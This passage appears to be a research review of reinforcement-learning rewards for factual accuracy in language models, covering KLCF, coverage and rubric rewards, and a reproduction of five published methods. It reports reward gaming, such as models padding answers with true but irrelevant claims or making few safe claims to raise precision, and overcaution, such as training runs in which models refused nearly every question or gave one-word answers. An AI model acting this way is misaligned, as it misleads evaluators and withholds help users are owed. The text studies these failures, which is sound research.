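| Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

Training on the model's confidence removed most of the errors without any outside source, but it also reduced the number of correct facts, while training on Wikipedia scores increased that number. One possible reason is that Wikipedia scores give full credit to a true claim that the model recalls only some of the time, whereas confidence scores give it partial credit. The pattern did not hold for Llama 1 on medical questions, where training on confidence led to more correct claims and slightly more wrong ones.

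The score has a flaw that doesn't show in the averages. As the researchers describe it, a claim's score is the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest group, whether or not that group agrees with the claim. Their example biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist. If all 20 sampled answers were "the cello", this false claim would get a perfect score. The method therefore measures only whether the model has a settled answer to a question.

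### KLCF: a checklist drawn from the base model

Li and colleagues at Baidu wanted a reward that would discourage a model from making things up without making it say less. Their Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework (KLCF) aims to make the policy model state as much as possible of the knowledge the base model stored in its parameters during pretraining, and nothing beyond it.

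Most of the work happens before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The base model answers about 13,000 questions, with worked examples in the prompt to show it the format.
2. A smaller model extracts the atomic claims from its answers.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves the ten most relevant passages from a copy of Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-72B labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided.
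4. The supported claims for each question, minus duplicates and minor details, become a checklist. The supported and refuted claims from all the questions, in a ratio of two to one, also serve to train a truthfulness model, which is a copy of the base model that estimates the probability that a claim is true.

During reinforcement learning, a verifier model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Let C, X and M be the numbers of items in these three groups. The rewards are

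- Recall reward = C/(C + X + M)
- Precision reward = C/(C + X)
- Truthfulness reward = the average probability of being true, over all claims in the answer

and the factual reward is their weighted sum. The best weights in the experiments were ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness.

The precision reward is narrower than ordinary precision because it counts only checklist items. An answer could include 20 made-up claims about matters the checklist does not mention without changing its recall or precision reward. Only the truthfulness model would detect them.

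Suppose the checklist for a question about Oasis has ten items. A full answer gets eight right, contradicts one and omits one, and its claims have an average truthfulness of 0.80. A cautious answer gets three right and omits seven, with an average truthfulness of 0.95.

| | Full answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall reward | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Precision reward | 8/9 = 0.89 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
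| Truthfulness reward | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Factual reward | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The full answer gets a slightly higher factual reward, although the cautious one scores 0.15 higher on truthfulness alone. If the full answer's average truthfulness were 0.75, its factual reward would fall just below 0.80 and the cautious answer would win.

The complete reward adds a small bonus for general quality and subtracts points for faulty formatting and for length. The length penalty begins at 850 tokens and reaches a full point at 2,048. This penalty keeps the recall reward from producing ever longer answers. GRPO then compares the eight answers in each group.

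### Results at three model sizes

Li and colleagues applied this training directly to base models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table compares each base model, given ten examples in its prompt, to its trained version. Recall is Recall@32 on LongWiki and Recall@64 on the other two sets. People selected the prompts in Factory for their difficulty.

| Score | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
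| LongWiki: precision | 0.359 → 0.487 | 0.435 → 0.552 | 0.453 → 0.532 |
| LongWiki: recall | 0.529 → 0.633 | 0.661 → 0.681 | 0.664 → 0.812 |
| LongFact: precision | 0.600 → 0.675 | 0.685 → 0.704 | 0.691 → 0.747 |
| LongFact: recall | 0.522 → 0.724 | 0.614 → 0.776 | 0.531 → 0.784 |
| Factory: precision | 0.267 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.350 | 0.318 → 0.434 |
| Factory: recall | 0.203 → 0.258 | 0.239 → 0.296 | 0.234 → 0.307 |

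Precision and recall both rose for every model size on every dataset, which one would not expect from rewarding precision alone. On the FActScore biographies, the share of supported claims also rose, from 37% to 55% in the smallest model, from 47% to 61% in the middle one, and from 40% to 59% in the largest.

Base models are an easy comparison because they have not been trained to answer questions. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. On LongFact, its precision rose only from 0.788 to 0.808, but its recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686, or from about 26 supported claims to about 44. Before this training, the model had evidently been leaving out much that it could state correctly.

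Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the original model gave the wrong birthday and named the wrong Oxford college and the wrong American law school. The trained model got all three right. But its answer also inflated the count with claims that she speaks at international forums and works with non-governmental organisations, which are hard to get wrong about a famous human rights lawyer and tell the reader little.

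The researchers made a more demanding comparison with a third starting point, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek R1. They ran GRPO on it with three rewards: ordinary precision, precision with a reward for the number of claims, and KLCF.

| Reward | LongWiki: precision | Recall | LongFact: precision | Recall | Factory: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
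| None | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.760 | 0.403 | 0.286 | 0.138 |
| Precision | 0.647 | 0.472 | 0.780 | 0.406 | 0.351 | 0.143 |
| Precision and number of claims | 0.568 | 0.616 | 0.757 | 0.652 | 0.361 | 0.213 |
| KLCF | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.783 | 0.668 | 0.383 | 0.221 |

The precision reward did little for recall and reduced it on LongWiki. Simply rewarding more claims, which does not require knowing what the base model knows, produced most of the gain in recall that KLCF achieved. KLCF still led by 1 to 5 points on all six scores, so the checklist and the truthfulness model seem to add something.

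The published F1 scores for LongWiki warrant some caution. KLCF's F1 in this comparison is 0.651, higher than the average of its precision and recall (0.630). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which cannot exceed their ordinary average, either for one answer or across many, so the F1, precision and recall scores may come from different sets of answers.

### What each reward does alone

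The researchers also varied the weights while training the 14-billion-parameter base model.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki: precision | Recall | LongFact: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Checklist only (⅓, ⅔, 0) | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 |
| All three (¼, ¼, ½) | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 |
| No recall (0, ⅓, ⅔) | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.761 | 0.642 |
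| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 |

With the checklist reward alone, the model stated more facts, but its precision fell slightly below the starting level. With the truthfulness reward alone, precision rose by 29 points on LongWiki and recall fell by the same amount. Each reward failed in the way the worked example suggests.

The second failure was milder on LongFact and Factory. On LongFact, the truthfulness reward alone raised precision by 11 points and left recall slightly above its starting level. On Factory, it raised precision from 0.314 to 0.492 with no loss of recall. The model still withheld more facts than it did with the combined reward, but no more than the base model. LongWiki is therefore the main evidence that the truthfulness reward makes a model overcautious.

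The researchers picked the weights by comparing scores on the same test sets they used for their main results, which probably makes KLCF look a little better than it is. Their other headline measure, the win rate, is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's LongFact answers better than the base model's 94.6% of the time, but it did the same for the checklist-only model's answers 95.0% of the time, even though these were less precise than the base model's.

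Li and colleagues also tried applying the truthfulness model only to claims outside the checklist, since Wikipedia had already confirmed the claims on it. This lowered LongFact recall slightly, from 0.776 to 0.751. They blame gaps in the checklist. Another possible cause is that the formula gives zero for truthfulness to an answer whose claims are all on the checklist, so such an answer would gain by adding an unchecked claim.

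### The cost of checking

KLCF needs no searches during reinforcement learning, so each training step is faster. The table compares KLCF with a reward that checks claims with the FActScore method.

| Seconds per training step | KLCF | FActScore reward |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 35 | 35 |
| Computing rewards | 127 | 1,056 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 212 | 1,141 |

The whole step is 5.4 times faster, and the reward computation alone is 8.3 times faster. Preparing the checklists and models first takes about 20 hours, so KLCF saves time overall after about 78 steps.

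However, checking is slow partly because of how it is engineered. VeriScore, another claim-checking method, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, though they needed 32 additional processors.

The researchers say that the prepared material can be reused for other training runs and other model sizes. Reusing it with the same base model makes sense, but using it for another size would undermine the method's purpose. A checklist from the 32-billion-parameter model would require the 7-billion-parameter model to state facts that it may never have stored. In the experiments, each size had its own checklists and truthfulness model.

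### Consistency with which knowledge?

The reward reflects the base model's knowledge only through its sampled answers. A fact that the model mentions in one answer out of ten has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight answers (0.9 to the eighth power), and *Inside-Out* found facts that a model knew but never produced in 1,000 answers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the answers to each question contained about 38 supported claims on average, and the checklist kept about 11 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, but the filtering model dropped others as unimportant, so the recall reward gives no credit for stating them.

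The Wikipedia check then keeps the base model's false beliefs off the checklist. If Wikipedia contradicts one of the base model's beliefs, KLCF also uses that claim to train the truthfulness model to give low scores, and so trains the policy model away from that belief.

The same labels also count the base model's lucky guesses as true, because they depend only on Wikipedia. Yet the truthfulness model's instructions tell it to answer "False" if a claim is wrong or goes beyond its knowledge. About 17% of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims were undecided, more than four times as many as Wikipedia refuted, and the truthfulness model trained on none of them. These are often the claims for which a model most needs to recognise its own ignorance.

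One result does support the idea that the truthfulness model draws on stored knowledge. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter version was right 83% of the time, while the base model was right 81% of the time when given a few examples. Fine-tuning therefore added little to what the base model could already do. The truthfulness model still misjudged about one claim in six.

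KLCF therefore targets verified expressible knowledge, meaning the facts that the base model can be prompted to state and that Wikipedia confirms. The tests do not measure how closely a model matches this target, because precision depends on outside sources and recall on a fixed number of claims. The closest measure is the recall reward during training, which rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. By the end of training, the policy model stated roughly three quarters of the checklist facts, although these were facts for the questions it was trained on.

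Li and colleagues say they designed KLCF to make a model express honestly what it has learned, not to teach it new facts, and they call this a trade-off between honesty and correctness. The Wikipedia labels favour correctness whenever the two conflict, so the method is less strict about honesty than its name suggests.

KLCF can teach a model to leave doubtful claims out of a biography, but its factual reward gives no credit for saying that the model knows nothing about the person. If Wikipedia supports none of the base model's claims about a subject, the checklist is empty and the recall formula divides by zero. Average truthfulness is also undefined for an answer that makes no claims.

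### Other ways to reward coverage

Chen and colleagues reward coverage without finding out what the model knows. Their full formula is

S/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + b × W

where W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the last. The table gives averages over six test sets, with claims counted per answer.

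| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

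Adding the detail reward to precision improved both factual scores but made the answers worse, because the model filled them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. The preference term corrected this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* proposes a reward with all three terms, but its main result uses only precision and preference, with the weight on detail set to zero.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) later used the same reward as a baseline, along with a reward that retrieves evidence and gives the whole answer a single pass or fail.

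Some rewards check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the correct answer, on questions that require combining several facts. Because this part of the reward is an average, a model can raise it by taking only a few safe steps, just as it can raise precision by making only a few safe claims. Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the reasoning behind long answers. Performance improved when the model had a source document but fell on LongFact, possibly because the checker counted guesses as false claims even when the model later corrected them. KLCF ignores the reasoning but suggests step-by-step rewards as future work.

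Rubrics come closest to KLCF's checklist. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to list the required and optional points for each question, and a third model to merge the lists. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it includes all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points. The "mixed" reward in the table gives a weight of 0.5 to having no unsupported sentence, 0.4 to rubric coverage and 0.1 to beating the original model's answer.

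| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Rubric only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Mixed | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

The KLCF ablation showed the same pattern, with different models and a different checklist source. Rewarding support alone also harmed other abilities. On CL-bench, a test that scores answers against detailed checklists, it lowered the DeepSeek model's success rate from 6.4% to 1.7%, while using the mixed reward instead raised the rate to 9.5%.

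The rubric describes what a good answer should contain, whether or not the model being trained knows it. If the model doesn't know a required point, it can earn the credit only by guessing. The mixed reward drops by 0.5 for the first unsupported sentence but no further for later ones, so when an answer is likely to contain one error anyway, more guessing can earn credit without further penalty. KLCF avoids part of this problem by requiring only facts that the base model has already stated, and its truthfulness reward falls with every doubtful claim.

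Rewarding rubric coverage and penalizing unsupported sentences could not give the models knowledge they lacked. About half of the training questions in the rubric study came with a source document, as did some of the tests. When the models had to write biographies from memory, almost every answer contained unsupported claims, whichever reward the researchers used. The researchers attribute this to what the models know about the people, which training did not change.

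## Independent reproduction of five published methods

The teams that designed the rewards reported most of the gains from them described so far, and each team chose its own starting model, test questions and claim checker. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods from the papers and any code, data and trained models the original teams had released. They repeated each method in its original setup as closely as they could, then applied all five to the same model and compared them on the same tests.

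### The five methods and their rewards

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) grew out of an experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. The model was more accurate with retrieved documents in its prompt than from memory, scoring 55.4 on FActScore compared with 39.1. But when writing from memory, it scored lower after fine-tuning on the biographies written with retrieved documents (35.7) than after fine-tuning on those written from memory (37.9). The gap was much wider with DPO. The model scored 23.5 when it had written the preferred answer in each pair using retrieved documents, and 41.6 when it had written both answers from memory.

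FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual requests and on human answers to other requests. It then applies DPO to pairs of the model's answers, ranking the answers in some pairs by factual precision and in others by how well they follow the instruction.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers instead of ranking pairs. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's average, so the reward depends on recall as well as precision. *FactAlign* also labels individual sentences, so training can discourage a false sentence in an otherwise good answer.

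Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use GRPO on short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model can gain up to 1 more point for the share of claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and it gains or loses a point for format. Ignoring the format and reasoning rewards, an answer with probability q of being right earns 3q − 1 on average, so answering is better than refusing only if q is above two thirds. The threshold is the same with an error penalty of 2 if a correct answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0.

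Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the version of Chen and colleagues' long-answer reward that combines precision with a small bonus for relevance.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question and uses them to assign the question to one of four states.

| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | Knows, and its answers reflect this | Knows, but its answers don't reliably reflect this |
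| None is right | Doesn't know, but is "honest" | Doesn't know and isn't "honest" |

A model that wrongly names the Stone Roses six times out of six falls into the bottom-left cell, so this scheme treats a stable false belief as an honest lack of knowledge. The prompt then includes the state in words. A correct answer earns 1 point, and every answer also receives a bonus of +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state. This bonus is the same for all answers to a given question, so it can't favour one over another, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer.

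### Published and reproduced gains

The table compares the published results with those Amatya and colleagues obtained in each method's own setup. FLAME is compared with a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO.

| Method and score | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: FActScore on biographies | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME: win rate for helpfulness | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
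| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH: precision on known questions, gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues found that FLAME made biographies more accurate, but by about half as much as Lin and colleagues reported. It also made responses less helpful, contrary to the original claim. Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judging model, so they can't say what caused the lower win rate. Chen and colleagues saw a similar loss in one of their own baselines, where DPO on pairs chosen for factual precision raised precision by 23 points but lowered the win rate to 37.8%. But that baseline had no pairs ranked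 by helpfulness, so it did not test FLAME itself.

The model that Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model from scratch, leaving some general preference data out of the training mixture, they found no gain. They conclude that the published gain depends on those data. This is doubtful, because when the original study omitted the same data, F1@100 fell only from 61.74 to 61.33. If 61.74 is the full method's score, as is usual in such comparisons, the missing data can't explain why a gain of almost 25 points disappeared.

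KnowRL was unstable. In four of five training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. The fifth run followed the published recipe, with a preliminary fine-tuning stage and a low learning rate, and the model refused only 0.2%. Amatya and colleagues count this as a successful reproduction because the model did not end up refusing nearly every question. But a model that almost never refuses hasn't learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge either.

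The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and Amatya and colleagues predicted beforehand that its gain would be far below the published one. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run is weak evidence about the full method.

Most of FAITH's improvement came from fine-tuning with the model's estimated knowledge state in the prompt, not from reinforcement learning. In Dong and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, this fine-tuning gave an average precision of 72.3%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then added 1.5 points. In the reproduction, reinforcement learning helped on two of four datasets. The model almost never refused, even though its estimated state marked between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown, as one would expect when the reward gives refusals no advantage over errors.

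### The common test

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues applied every method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. The short questions came from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows percentages of all questions, except in the fourth column.

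| Model | SimpleQA: correct | Declined | Correct when attempted | TruthfulQA: correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 18.1 | 41.6 | 10.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 21.5 | 42.4 | 10.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 17.1 | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 18.0 | 40.3 | 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 23.1 | 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 2.9 |

No method improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and two, FactGRPO and FAITH, made the model much less reliable. The untrained model gave wrong answers to about 15% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 53% for the FactGRPO version and 95% for the FAITH version. The FactGRPO version declined to answer less often than the untrained model on SimpleQA, where the untrained model was usually wrong when it answered, and more often on TruthfulQA, where the untrained model was right almost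 half the time.

Both models already behaved this way after supervised fine-tuning, so the rewards did not cause this damage. For every method with a separate supervised stage, the stage after it changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

The long answers were biographies and replies to other factual requests from a set called Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore extracted the claims and checked them against web search results. Amatya and colleagues also computed the scores after using another language model to remove claims that did not address the request. The table gives the results for 490 biographies. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model.

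| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filtering | F1@20 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281* | 0.237* | 0.291* |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342* |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372* | 0.036* |

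FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies contain almost no information. The only other significant improvement is in FactGRPO's F1@20 after filtering, which is 0.017 higher than the untrained model's. This difference is not significant when K is 23. On Alpaca-Fact, no method is significantly better than the untrained model on any of these scores.

### True but irrelevant claims

The FactGRPO reward gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. Amatya and colleagues first trained the model without the relevance bonus. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, this version replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. The relevance bonus adds at most 0.1, so even with it, a short and relevant answer would have trouble scoring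 as high. Training again with the bonus made no measurable difference.

The incentive is clear, but the run doesn't show that the model learned to exploit it. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. On Alpaca-Fact, filtering lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of exploitation in their experiment with a reward for detail but no relevance term.

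### One-word answers

FAITH shortened the average biography from 274 words to 3. Dong and colleagues built the method for short questions, and its training answers are names and phrases from quiz datasets, so the supervised stage taught the model to answer every request with a name or phrase. The reward did not correct this because it counts an answer as correct if it appears inside the reference answer. "Holmes" would count as correct when the reference answer is "Ernest Holmes".

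Such a model's score depends heavily on how empty answers are counted. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 0.101 if replies without claims count as zero, and 0.781 if the average excludes them.

### Scores that leave out refusals

On SimpleQA, FLAME gave fewer correct answers than the untrained model but was more accurate on the questions it attempted. The untrained model attempted 188 of the 1,000 questions and got 34 right, or 18.1%. FLAME attempted 149 and got 32 right, or 21.5%. By declining more often, FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones.

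The released KnowRL model is a more extreme case. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions and reproduced the published rise in accuracy, which counts only attempted questions. The original model declined 10% of the questions and got 9 right, while the trained model declined 93% and got 2 of its 35 attempts right, an accuracy of 5.7%. One more correct answer would have raised that to 8.6%.

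Ren and colleagues report the same pattern in a less extreme form. In their test on 300 SimpleQA questions, training a DeepSeek model raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7% and cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at 1.7%.

Their ablation suggests that most of this change came from the point for refusing, not from checking the reasoning. A model trained with only the format reward got 74.0% wrong. Adding the reward for supported claims in the reasoning increased errors to 80.7%, while adding the reward for the final answer, which includes the point for refusing, reduced them to 60.7%. With all the rewards, errors were 57.7%, but they rose to 78.7% when a refusal lost a point instead of earning one.

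### How much the measures move

Amatya and colleagues found that several choices in scoring changed the results more than the training methods did:

- Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the models that wrote long answers.
- Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.
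- Changing K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331, with the same answers.
- Using a different model to grade TruthfulQA changed up to a third of the labels.

When VeriScore extracted claims from the same answers twice, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers. Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a precision of 25.9% on biographies in Chen and colleagues' evaluation and 35.8% in this one, though both used VeriScore.

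A change that shifts every model's score by a similar amount matters less than one that alters the ranking. Changing K mostly left the models in the same order, and FactGRPO and FAITH did badly on TruthfulQA under both graders. But the evidence source affected the ranking. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's with web search and significantly above it with Wikipedia. The finding that no method clearly helps therefore depends partly on using web evidence.

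Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They chose 50 claims from each of the six models, with equal numbers that VeriScore had marked as supported and unsupported. The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of those. They confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

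VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. Its mistakes matter more in training, because a reward based on this checker would penalise many supported claims and could teach a model to withhold facts it knows. The relevance filter also removed too many claims. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so filtering overstates how much of an answer is irrelevant. These figures cover only the claims on which both annotators agreed, which are probably easier to judge, and the balanced sample does not represent the mix of claims in ordinary answers.

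### How far the negative result reaches

The common test used one 8-billion-parameter model and one training run per method, so it can't show how much the results would vary with another run or a larger model. It also had limited power to detect small gains. The untrained model got only 34 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions right. It already declined 81% of the questions, so a method that teaches abstention had little room to improve it.

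Some of the methods also differed from their original versions. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to train a model on its own answers because they found that answers from a better-informed source could increase hallucination. But in the common test, Llama 2 70B, not the model being trained, generated the factual answers for FLAME's supervised stage. This departs from the method's central idea, so the results are weak evidence about FLAME as Lin and colleagues proposed it.

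For FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues trained an adapter, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained all the weights. They kept the original learning rate, which is a tenth of the rate that Ren and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used for adapters during reinforcement learning. The low learning rate and the short run may explain why the reward stage changed so little. Amatya and colleagues suggest that the reward had little left to change because the supervised stage had already fixed the format and length of the answers. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

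Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five original teams about differences between the papers and the released code. By the time they published, only the FAITH team had replied. It confirmed that the settings for Llama 3 were lost and provided training data for a final stage that corrects answers using retrieved documents. The reproduction had already left that stage out.

KLCF and TruthRL were not among the five methods, but Ren and colleagues trained a model with TruthRL to compare it with KnowRL. On their 300 SimpleQA questions, TruthRL reduced the DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 61.0% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 37.7%. Correct answers fell from 1.7% to 1.3%, which is one question. A second team has therefore found that TruthRL's reward reduces errors. However, the model knew too few of the answers for this test to show whether the reward also makes a model withhold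 facts it knows.
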